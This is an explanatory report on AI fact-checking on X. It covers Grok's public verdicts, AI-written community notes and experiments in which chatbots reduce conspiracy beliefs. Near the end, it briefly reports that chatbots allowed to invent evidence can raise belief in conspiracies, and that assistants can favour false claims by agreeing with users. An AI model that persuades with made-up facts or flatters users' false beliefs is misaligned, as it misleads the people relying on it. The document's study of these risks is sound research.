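Speed could then make a large difference. If an AI writer drafts a note when a post reaches X's longest list, at about three hours old, and ratings take another six hours, the note appears after about nine hours, half the earlier median for human notes. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes that early prevented about 25% of a post's reposts, roughly twice the average. Evidence of such a gain is weak so far. The Community Writer's notes made up 52% of displayed notes but received only 55% of the views, so they either appear not much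 earlier than other notes or are on less popular posts.

The share of posts that get notes would still limit the benefit. If X displayed notes on twice as many of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, true and false alike, the truth-spread link would rise only from about 1.006 to 1.013, by the same rough calculation. If each note also prevented 25% of reposts, the link would be about 1.03.

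## What happens when users ask an AI assistant to check a post in public?

Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post and usually get a public verdict within a minute or two. Unlike Community Notes, Grok doesn't need raters to agree first, and it can confirm that a post is true, which X's rules prevent displayed notes from doing. The verdicts seem to be right much more often than wrong, though they are least reliable on images and videos from breaking news. Each verdict reaches very few people, so its main effect is probably on the person who asked.

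### How a public check works

A reader who doubts the insulin story replies to it with something like "@grok is this true?" Grok then posts an answer beneath that reply, visible to anyone who opens the conversation and scrolls far enough. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a bot on X that works the same way. Readers can also ask privately by pressing a button on the post that opens a chat with Grok.

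X began letting users tag Grok in public posts in March 2025. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, counted more than 7.1 million posts that tagged Grok in the last week of August 2025. Grok answered only about 62% of the requests they tracked between August and November. X has since limited replies to paying subscribers at times of high demand.

Grok has become faster at answering. Its median response time was 2.7 minutes in the spring of 2025, according to *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), and 59 seconds in January and February 2026, according to Wack and Warren. Users take much longer to ask. When they wanted to verify a post, they first tagged Grok a median of six hours after it went up, and by then a typical misleading post has already done much of its spreading.

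### Who asks, and about what

*Fact-checking using AI*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and two co-authors (latest version September 2026), is the largest study of these requests. According to Wack and Warren, it counts 1,555,275 requests in English for Grok or Perplexity to check a fact from February to September 2025. Volume seems to have stayed high since. Wack and Warren collected a random tenth of the replies that tagged Grok with one of four phrases, such as "is this true", in January and February 2026. Their sample of 47,899 requests implies about 8,000 a day for those phrases alone.

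Fact-checking is still a minority use of Grok. Bobek and colleagues put it at 17.8% of requests and Mei and colleagues at 21.7%. An earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) put it at 7.6% for Grok and Perplexity together. The estimates differ partly because the researchers defined fact-checking differently. Mei and colleagues, for example, allowed one exchange to count as both a fact-check and an attempt to win an argument.

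About 90% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's data asked whether a factual claim was true. Only 5% asked whether an image or video was authentic, and slightly fewer asked whether somebody had really said something. War and politics were the most common identifiable topics. Wack and Warren used an LLM to classify the requests, and it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question, for example because the user was tagging Grok to mock the post's author.

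Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Both groups were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, which matches earlier research based on the judgements of professional fact-checkers and ordinary people.

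Asking a bot may feel safer than correcting a stranger. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 replies that corrected a false post directly with 50 that brought in Grok. Within a day, 36 of the direct corrections had drawn a personal attack and none of the Grok ones had. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the study's design favours Grok. Someone who only asks whether a claim is true gives other users little to attack, and the study did not count insults aimed at Grok itself. The sample also included only corrections that had received a reply, and Grok's own answer could apparently count as one, whereas a direct correction needed a reply from another user.

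### How often are the verdicts right?

Wack and Warren's final sample covers 29,294 posts, and they recovered an answer from Grok for 24,439 of them. Grok rated 40.0% of these posts true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge the rest. Of the posts it rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true, though the share that were actually true may differ.

Wack and Warren checked a sample of Grok's verdicts with Perplexity's search-based model. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Someone who adopted Grok's clear verdicts would therefore agree with Perplexity about 82% of the time, compared with about half the time by guessing. That would be a large gain in belief discernment for the person asking. But the two systems may make some of the same mistakes, since both search the web and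 may find the same inaccurate page.

Human fact-checkers provide a more independent test. Renault's team hired three professionals to rate 188 posts. In the September 2026 version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The February version, which is still widely cited, covered only 100 posts and showed a larger gap. The Grok bot agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

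On the newer figures, Grok agreed with a professional about as often as another professional did. With a sample of 188 posts, though, Grok's true agreement rate could still be several points lower than the professionals'. The standard is also easy to meet because professionals often disagreed with each other, though they may seldom have given opposite verdicts. When Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared Grok with Perplexity on the same posts, the two agreed only 52.6% of the time, but most disagreements involved an intermediate rating. One rated a post "true" and the other "false" only 13.6% of the time.

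In the first version of the study, the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that community notes had marked misleading (reported in Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). Not all of these ratings are errors, because some notes add context to a post whose main claim is correct.

Readers often can't easily check an assistant's answer. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or "searches", and the rest gave no evidence. Displayed community notes, by contrast, usually include a link.

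### Why breaking news is harder

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport got 6.8 million views on X. The uploader said it was real and tagged Grok, which contradicted him. Other users kept asking, and Grok answered 312 times. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that, before the post had a community note, 31% of the answers confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite verdicts within the same minute, and in some answers it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

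Inconsistent answers are a particular problem in public, because people can keep asking until they get the answer they want. If each answer had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, someone who asked three times would have a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation to screenshot. Rewording the question can also change the answer. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a post comparing two Indian states. Grok and Perplexity both endorsed the post, but Perplexity's answer changed when another user phrased the question differently.

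Access to current news does not always solve the problem. In another case from the same war, Grok accepted a fake video of collapsing buildings as real because CBS, CNN and *Newsweek* had accurately reported strikes on Tel Aviv. The reports made the footage plausible but didn't show whether it was real. Grok did better on a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. DFRLab examined more than 170 answers and found that Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim.

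These problems persisted into 2026. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, lists false answers Grok gave about US strikes on Iran, the attack at Bondi Beach and the killing of Alex Pretti. He advises against relying on Grok for fast-moving news, although he thinks its verdicts may be more right than wrong overall. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes missed manipulated images and sometimes answered correctly, citing professionals such as the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh.

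Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran the most recent systematic test. From February 2026, its reporters asked several assistants a neutral question about a claim just before publishing their own article on it. They used Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most involved pictures and videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window as real, and Grok and ChatGPT mistook footage of a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv.

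OpenAI objected that Full Fact's test had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retried them. X did not respond.

OpenAI's point about links is fair, because a user who uploads a picture may well get a better answer. Still, an assistant that can't see a picture should say so instead of calling the picture real. Google's retest is less persuasive because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when published fact-checks would have been available for many of the claims. The errors also included several by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then in Google's newest generation of models. Neither objection applies to DFRLab's findings, which come from answers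 that Grok gave to real users on X.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from its 39 errors. It also tested claims that professional fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, many of them about new images. Most questions to Grok on X are about ordinary factual claims, so Full Fact's results and the 82% agreement with Perplexity are compatible. But a new fake image during a war may spread much further than the average post that users ask about.

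### What better evidence can and cannot fix

Once somebody has published a good fact-check, assistants often correct themselves. All the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture changed their answer after Full Fact's article appeared. Grok did something similar with the airport video, citing the community note 67 times after X displayed it. But corrections sometimes failed. Two Gemini models still called a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

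In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how much good evidence helps models check claims. They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to rate more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked, using PolitiFact's six ratings from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the six ratings equally, so a model can't score well just by recognising the most common ones.

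Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 at fact-checking without outside evidence. Models designed to reason step by step scored just 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found useful sources. The researchers then built a database of PolitiFact article summaries and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. Scores rose by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

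That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the rating. The low scores without evidence are also partly due to the six-point scale, since rating a claim "Mostly True" when PolitiFact rated it "Half True" counts as an error. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may search better.

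The experiment does show that models can use a fact-check well if they find one. That should help with old rumours and recycled images, and it gives X a reason to connect Grok to a database of fact-checks and community notes. Fact-checks won't help with the insulin story in its first hour, because none exist yet. At that point the most useful evidence would be a statement from the hospital, and the best answer may be that nobody has confirmed the story.

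A database of fact-checks could also affect who trusts the answers. The search-enabled models cited almost entirely credible sources, but those sources leaned left overall, even excluding PolitiFact. Mantzarlis found that Grok relies on sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters, which its creator, Elon Musk, has disparaged. Republicans make up much of Grok's fact-checking audience, and some of them may distrust accurate answers based on such sources.

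### Do the answers change what people believe?

Early evidence was discouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT. It correctly identified most of the false headlines, but overall its fact-checks did not significantly improve how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones, either in what they believed or in what they would share. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its fact-checks were inconclusive.

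Later results are better. In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Better verdicts probably explain the difference from the 2024 experiment, where much of the harm came from wrong or uncertain verdicts. Grok's errors about breaking news could still mislead people in the same way.

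Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Everyone on X can see which bot is answering, so the polarised response is probably the more realistic one. Mei and colleagues found users accusing Grok both of obeying Musk and of being controlled by the mainstream media. Users have some reason to be wary, because Grok's owner can change how it answers.

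Politics also affected how people responded to AI fact-checks before Grok existed. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments in the United States and Britain during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both. These experiments predate today's assistants, so they are better evidence about attitudes to AI than about how persuasive a detailed answer from Grok is.

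Experiments may also overstate the benefits on X because they usually show fact-checks to everyone, while users of X choose to ask. When DeVerna and colleagues let participants decide whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who looked were more likely to share both true and false headlines, according to PsyPost. They may have already made up their minds and ignored accurate warnings. Someone who tags Grok to win an argument could do the same. Other people reading the thread might be more open to persuasion, but there are usually few of them.

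### How many people see the replies?

Bobek and colleagues examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. The median answer had 44 impressions and no likes, replies or reposts. In the autumn of 2025, Mei and colleagues checked answers 48 hours after posting and found a median of 20 views. The posts that started those conversations had a median of 39,304 views, about 2,000 times as many. Users reposted fewer than one in 20 of Grok's answers.

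Answers get little attention mainly because of where they appear. About half of the requests in Mei and colleagues' sample came deep in a conversation, and the people who tagged Grok had far fewer followers than the people who wrote the original posts. The median request also came nearly eight hours after the conversation began.

Grok and community notes have almost opposite strengths, as the table shows. Except for the views, its figures come from Wack and Warren.

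| | Grok's answers | Community notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questioned posts with one | At least 83% | 3.3% displayed |
| Typical timing | 59 seconds after a question | 7.3 hours after the first question, if displayed |
| Can it confirm a true post publicly? | Yes | No |
| Who sees it | A median of 20 to 44 views | Anyone who sees the post while the note is up |

Of the posts that displayed a note, only 5.7% had one before a user first asked Grok about them. For posts without a note at that point, Grok's answer was often the only check available, and most of those posts never got a note. The answer is useful to the person who asks but almost no use to everyone else who sees the insulin story.

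### Does Grok replace community notes?

If people ask Grok instead of writing or requesting Community Notes, corrections that everyone can see could be replaced by ones that hardly anyone sees. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found signs of this in a working paper that Indicator describes. They used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to project how participation in Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months afterwards, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also noticed a substantial drop in proposed notes. They speculate that LLMs may be a substitute for notes but say their data do not establish the cause.

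Bobek and colleagues studied 69,157 posts on which users had tagged Grok. After allowing for differences in topic, popularity and author, they found no significant relationship between how many Grok requests a post had and whether it received a note request or a displayed note.

Both findings could be right. Bobek and colleagues make no causal claim. Every post they studied had at least one request to Grok, so they couldn't compare posts that had Grok answers with posts that had none. If Grok made contributors lose interest in the whole programme, notes would become rarer on all posts, and comparing these posts with each other wouldn't reveal it.

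Zhou and Hou's method can detect a general decline, but anything else that changed in early 2025 could be responsible. Gizmodo, citing NBC News, reported that the number of notes fell from 120,000 in January 2025 to 60,000 in May, and listed other possible causes, including slow notes and disagreements among contributors. The US presidency also changed hands in January, so participation may have been unusually high during the period Zhou and Hou used for their projection. People were still writing about as many notes a month the following autumn and winter as in May, so the programme did not keep shrinking as people went on using Grok.

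Grok seems likely to replace some use of notes, especially requests for them, since asking Grok takes about as much effort and usually produces an answer. There is less reason to think that Grok has discouraged people from writing notes. X's limit on free users makes it possible to test whether people ask Grok instead of requesting notes. If they do, free users should request more notes when only subscribers can get answers from Grok, while subscribers' requests should not increase.

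The airport video suggests that a loss of notes would also make Grok less accurate. But X now uses people's questions to Grok to help choose posts for AI note writers, so some questions may lead to notes that would not otherwise exist. X began doing this after the periods studied by Zhou and Hou and by Bobek and colleagues, so neither result can show whether it has made up for any loss of human notes.

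### Do public answers change reposts?

No study seems to have measured whether a public answer from an AI assistant changes how often people repost the post it checks. The nearest evidence is an experiment with fictional posts, described in LSE USAPP (2025), a blog on American politics. The experiment suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation from other Republicans. But those fact-checks were labels on the posts, which participants could hardly miss, whereas users might not see an assistant's answer far down a conversation.

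The airport video suggests that Grok's answers probably have little direct effect on reposts. If each of its 312 answers received 147 views, the average in Mei and colleagues' data, they would have had about 46,000 views in total, or 0.7% of the video's 6.8 million. Even if every view came from a different person who had not yet decided whether to repost the video, and every answer was correct and halved that person's chance of reposting it, reposts would have fallen by only about 0.3%. Answers under a viral post probably get more views than average, but they would need over 30 times the average to match the 11.6% reduction from an average displayed note.

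The same limit applies to true posts. If Grok confirms that the hospital's operating theatres have flooded, the person who asked may repost the news with more confidence. This will hardly affect how far the news spreads unless that person has a large following.

Researchers could measure how Grok's answers affect reposts by comparing posts on which Grok answered the first request with similar posts on which it did not. They would track reposts every few minutes, as Slaughter and colleagues did for notes. This would work only if Grok's failures to answer had little to do with the post itself, for example because of limits on how often a user can ask. X could run a cleaner experiment by pinning Grok's answer directly beneath a random selection of the posts that users ask about. That would also show whether wider visibility is worth the risk, since pinning would expose as many people to Grok's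 mistakes as to its corrections.

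## Can a conversation with a chatbot correct a false belief?

Talking with a chatbot for about eight minutes lowers people's belief in a conspiracy theory by roughly 20% on average, and much of the drop remains a month or two later. The facts the chatbot presents seem to cause most of the drop. However, researchers paid most of the participants in these experiments, and nobody tracked what any of the participants posted afterwards.

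### How the experiment worked

The best-known test is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because they were too general. Two people may both think that 9/11 was an inside job but have different reasons, and a leaflet that answers one person's reasons will miss the other's. An LLM can respond to the reasons each person gives.

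Participants, all in the United States, began by describing a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, summarized the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers dropped anyone who rated it below 50. They then gave the model each remaining person's reasons and rating, and instructed it to persuade them to stop believing the theory. After three rounds of messages, participants rated the same sentence again.

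A control group chatted with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. The study needed this group because everyone started with a high rating, and some people would have given a lower one the second time by chance. But the control group's ratings hardly changed.

Belief fell by about 20% among people who discussed their theory with the chatbot. A fall of that size would take someone from 80 to 64, still on the believing side of the scale. In the original article's first experiment, 27.4% of people who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The conversation therefore made about one believer in four doubtful and many of the others less sure.

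The fall was larger than the control group's by 16.8 points in the first experiment, 12.3 points in the second, and 11.0 points in an extra test on a less attentive pool of survey-takers. In standard deviations, the two main results were 1.15 and 0.79, against an average of 0.29 for written political fact-checks. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of conversation, because the participants all started on the same half of the scale. When people's starting ratings are so similar, the same fall in points amounts to more standard deviations.

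The change also seemed to last. Costello and colleagues recontacted people from the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found that their beliefs had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their old beliefs, the difference from the control group would have been 12.7 points.

A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims the model had made in sample conversations about 11 kinds of theory, and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false. With a sample of that size, up to about 2% of the model's claims could still have been false, but the model clearly wasn't persuading people by making things up.

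### The error in the data

In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the article and the published analysis code gave different rules for screening out participants, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues found both problems after learning that some of the article's figures were hard to reproduce. They sent the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

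The corrected data came out in September 2026 as an update to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After screening, the dataset has 2,094 participants, 748 in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The main analyses include the 2,044 who gave ratings both before and after the conversation, compared with 2,190 people in the original article. The average reduction in belief is still about 20%. *Science* does not appear to have published a formal correction as of early December 2026, and the article's more detailed figures, including the 27.4% above, may change slightly when it does.

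The error is unlikely to have created the effect. The correction removed a net 146 people, or about 7% of the original sample. If the true effect were zero, those people would have needed an average difference of around 200 points to produce the published result, but the scale only goes up to 100. This is only a rough check, because the new screening rules may also have added some people and removed others.

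Independent replications are more reassuring. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students at Dartmouth College reproduced the results in two of their own experiments. Nyhan's results are particularly useful because several of the other studies in this area share authors with the original one.

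### Does the evidence persuade people, or the messenger?

A chatbot might change minds because it presents good evidence, because it is patient and polite, or because people regard a computer as neutral. *Just the facts* describes an experiment that tried to separate these explanations by giving 1,297 people one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. Some participants knew from the start that the AI would try to change their minds. Others were told to debate it. In other versions, the AI kept its answers short, or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade.

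Belief fell in all but one of these versions. When the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence, it had no detectable effect, even though it could still charm, sympathise and ask questions. With eight versions, each group had only about 160 people, so the study could have missed a small effect. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach, though people don't always know what changed their minds.

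In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026), Wardle, Brown and Scales report that in the transcripts of the 2024 study, the chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing without being told to. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method based on open questions, affirmation and reflecting back what the other person has said. These techniques may make people more willing to listen, but *Just the facts* suggests that they would not have been enough without the counterevidence.

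The chatbot's persuasiveness doesn't seem to depend on its being an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people that tested whether the same messages would work if they seemed to come from a human. They did, according to Dolan (2025) in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. Another study, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, describes the AI label as a disadvantage in the rest of its title.

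In the 2024 study, the conversation had a larger effect on participants who trusted generative AI more, and on those who trusted institutions more. Even among people with minimal trust in AI, the estimated fall in belief was typically about 10 points.

It is less clear that the conversation itself is necessary. If people are persuaded by the facts, a well-written page that answers a person's particular reasons might be nearly as persuasive. Altay and colleagues found in 2022 that a chatbot arguing for the safety of genetically modified food was no more persuasive than a list of the same arguments. But that chatbot was much less flexible than an LLM, and people's objections to modified food may be more predictable than their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. A fair test would compare a full conversation with a single tailored reply. The single reply would be cheaper for a platform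 to provide and much easier to get people to read.

### Other theories and other models

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues chose a harder target in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In January 2025, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,224 US adults who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Participants' supporting arguments varied widely. For example, 60% of the claims made for the "Great Replacement" theory each came from only one participant, so a standard rebuttal would have missed most of them.

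Belief fell by 13.1 points more after debunking than after an unrelated conversation. A third group read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it. Belief fell by 9.3 points more after debunking than after this statement. The researchers take this as evidence that participants weren't just giving the answer they thought was wanted, since the statement also made that answer obvious. This is mostly convincing, although arguing with an AI for several minutes may put more pressure on people to give that answer than reading a single statement does.

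The effect faded more than in the 2024 study. Average belief among people who had the debunking conversation was 82.3 before it, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 about a month later, so four-fifths of the fall remained. But the control group's belief had also fallen by then. When the researchers estimated how much of each person's immediate change remained, they got 49%. The effect still lasted longer than those of the fact-checks that Hoes and colleagues tested, which were gone within a week.

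Debunking the belief had no significant effect on how favourably participants viewed Jews overall. Among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose 7.3 points more than in the control group. The direct comparison with the control group was no longer significant a month later, when the sample was smaller.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether an AI could correct beliefs tied to a party. They studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Fact-checking conversations tailored to people's evidence worked about as well as those tailored to their values, and both worked better than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the fraud theory was wrong. People with the strongest beliefs changed most, perhaps partly because they had the most room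 to change.

The results for health are less uniform. In the original 2024 article, belief in theories about the COVID-19 pandemic fell 11.8 points more than in the control group. Wardle and colleagues also cite research by Altay and colleagues in which information from a chatbot improved attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and intentions to get vaccinated. That research was about hesitancy, which is often easier to change than a belief that a vaccine is part of a plot.

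New events are the most relevant case for online spread. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 US adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. People who held conspiratorial views about the attack had a five-turn conversation with an LLM that tried to reduce their belief. An LLM's training data contains nothing about an attack that happened last week, so a chatbot needs another source of current information. The insulin story would be even harder to handle in its first hour, when a chatbot that argued confidently against it could turn out to be wrong.

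The effect appears with models from several companies. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Debunking lowered belief by 17 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 18 with Grok 4 and 25 with Gemini 3 Pro.

### Who would choose to have the conversation?

After the 2024 article came out, anyone could try the chatbot online under the name DebunkBot. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, studied the site's visitors. It had had more than 30,000 by January 2025, but the vast majority left without finishing a conversation. About a third of those who did finish refused to let researchers use their data, and Dollman points out that these may be the people researchers most want to study.

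The remaining users were not representative of conspiracy believers. Among those who gave their politics, 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 11.5% were Republicans or leaned Republican. More users had a doctorate than had only a high-school diploma. Many probably came because they had read about the research, and some described theories they didn't believe.

Of these users, 61% were less certain of their theory after the conversation, 23% equally certain and 17% more certain. The most common pair of ratings was 100 before and 100 after. The site had no control group, so there is no way to tell how many of the 17% had really become more convinced and how many were joking or moving the slider carelessly. The results show that debunking can still look effective outside a paid survey, although these users had little need for it.

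People who already accept the mainstream view may also be more inclined to believe a chatbot. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. Whether they found the information credible depended mainly on who they were. Younger people found it more credible, as did those who accepted the scientific consensus, followed the subject and were already familiar with ChatGPT.

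Even in the paid experiments, the most committed believers changed their minds less. In the original 2024 article, belief among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world fell only 5.8 points more than in the control group. Rabb and colleagues found a weaker effect among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall.

Wardle and colleagues looked at how such people resisted. Some treated the chatbot like a gullible person who trusted official sources. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others called all chatbots liberal or said there was no point in arguing with a computer. Wardle and colleagues worry that these conversations may have strengthened some people's beliefs, or put them off AI in general.

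The 2024 data give some reason to doubt that this was common. Costello and colleagues used a statistical method to find groups that responded differently, and estimated that belief fell in every group, by between 6.6 and 20.5 points. But group averages can hide individuals who moved the other way. Detecting them would require following up with the people who argued hardest, as Wardle and colleagues recommend.

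The practical difficulty is getting believers to start the conversation. Someone who is sure that the hospital has run out of insulin has no reason to visit a debunking website. Costello and colleagues suggest that search engines could answer conspiracy-related searches with an AI summary that invites a reply, and that AI accounts could respond to people who post such theories. Those responses would at least reach the person who posted, but hardly anyone else would see them, as Grok's answers show.

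### Does a changed belief change what people share?

The 2024 study measured intended behaviour as well as belief. After the conversation, participants in its second experiment were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of the theory, but few had wanted to beforehand. If they did unfollow those accounts, they would see fewer false posts and have fewer chances to repost them, but the study recorded only what they said they would do.

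Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closer to measuring sharing. They asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about a theory they were unsure of, and to say how likely they would be to share the post publicly, both before and after talking to one of four AI models. The model argued against the theory with half the participants and for it with the other half. Among participants whose model argued against it, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Participants didn't publish their posts, because the researchers thought it would be unethical to have people spread posts written after a chatbot had argued for the theory.

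After debunking, changes in people's belief in the theory were only weakly correlated with changes in their willingness to share it (0.34), explaining about 12% of the variation. On average, debunking made people less willing to share the theory even when it did not reduce their belief in it. They may have become more cautious about looking foolish or misleading others. That caution would slow the spread of a false claim nearly as well as persuading them would.

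The effect would probably be smaller on a real platform. The participants started out unsure of the theory, and committed believers may be keener to post. The experiment had no group that wrote two posts without discussing the theory in between, so some of the change might come from writing about it a second time. People's intentions also tend to change more than their behaviour. Accuracy prompts, for example, had a much smaller effect on Facebook than in surveys.

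The number of people who have such conversations matters even more. Suppose that a conversation halves someone's chance of reposting the insulin story, and that 1% of the people who see the story have already had one. R in the branching example would fall from 0.9 to 0.8955, and the expected cascade would shrink from 10 people to about 9.6. If 10% had had the conversation, the cascade would shrink to about 6.9. That would be a useful reduction, but it would require reaching one in ten potential sharers before they saw a story that may be only hours old. The benefit would be smaller in both cases if most people who choose such conversations would never have shared the story anyway, as the evidence on DebunkBot's visitors suggests.

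A conversation about an old theory has more time to affect what someone posts. People repost claims about 9/11 or the moon landing year after year, so a change in belief that lasts for months could prevent many reposts by the same person. Researchers could measure this by asking people for permission to follow their public accounts, randomly assigning some of them to a debunking conversation, and counting everyone's posts about the theory for the next few months. Because participants would post as they normally do, the study would avoid the ethical problem as long as no chatbot argued for the theory.

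### Do people get better at judging the next claim?

The 2024 study partly tested whether talking someone out of one false theory helps with others they meet without a chatbot at hand. People in the first experiment also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Belief in the ones they had accepted at the start fell by 9.4 points after a debunking conversation about a different theory, and by 3.3 points in the control group. A difference of 5.3 points remained two months later.

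All 15 theories were false, however, so the fall could reflect better judgement or simply more doubt about anything that sounds like a conspiracy. Some real conspiracies sound just as strange, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of mind-control experiments. About 1.2% of participants, around two dozen people, chose to discuss a true conspiracy of this kind. The conversation did not significantly lower their belief in it, although the AI was instructed to argue against it. But with so few people, the margin of error ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

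Wardle and colleagues argue that experiments like these leave out how people evaluate what a chatbot tells them. Participants who change their rating may have weighed the evidence and found it convincing, or may have deferred to a chatbot that was fluent and seemed to know everything. Belief would fall equally in both cases, but the difference would show later, when the person had to judge a new claim alone or when a chatbot argued just as fluently for something false. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to record whether participants check the AI's claims, and to interview them about what they think it knows and whose interests it serves. They also point out that nearly all of this research has taken place in English and in wealthy countries, while a model may have much less information about rumours in places and languages that its training data barely covers.

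## Does AI persuasion favour true claims over false ones?

A chatbot allowed to invent evidence can raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it can lower it. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information gives the true side a clear advantage. Ordinary assistants usually have no side to argue, but they can still favour false claims by agreeing with users who already believe them.

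### Why truth might win, and why it might not

One reason to expect AI persuasion to favour true claims is that they have more and better evidence behind them. If a hospital has insulin, there will be delivery records, a pharmacist who can confirm it and patients who received some today. Somebody arguing that it has run out has less evidence to use. People respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and AI has made arguments very easy to produce, so the quality of the evidence should matter more than it used to.

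One argument against AI persuasion favouring true claims is that a persuader who is free to lie can use every helpful true fact and add invented ones, such as a quotation from a nurse who doesn't exist. A reader can't easily check the quotation mid-chat, so it may work as well as a real one. Lying is still risky, because an invented fact may contradict something the reader knows. Whether true claims have an advantage therefore depends partly on how often readers notice the invented facts.

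### The bunking experiments

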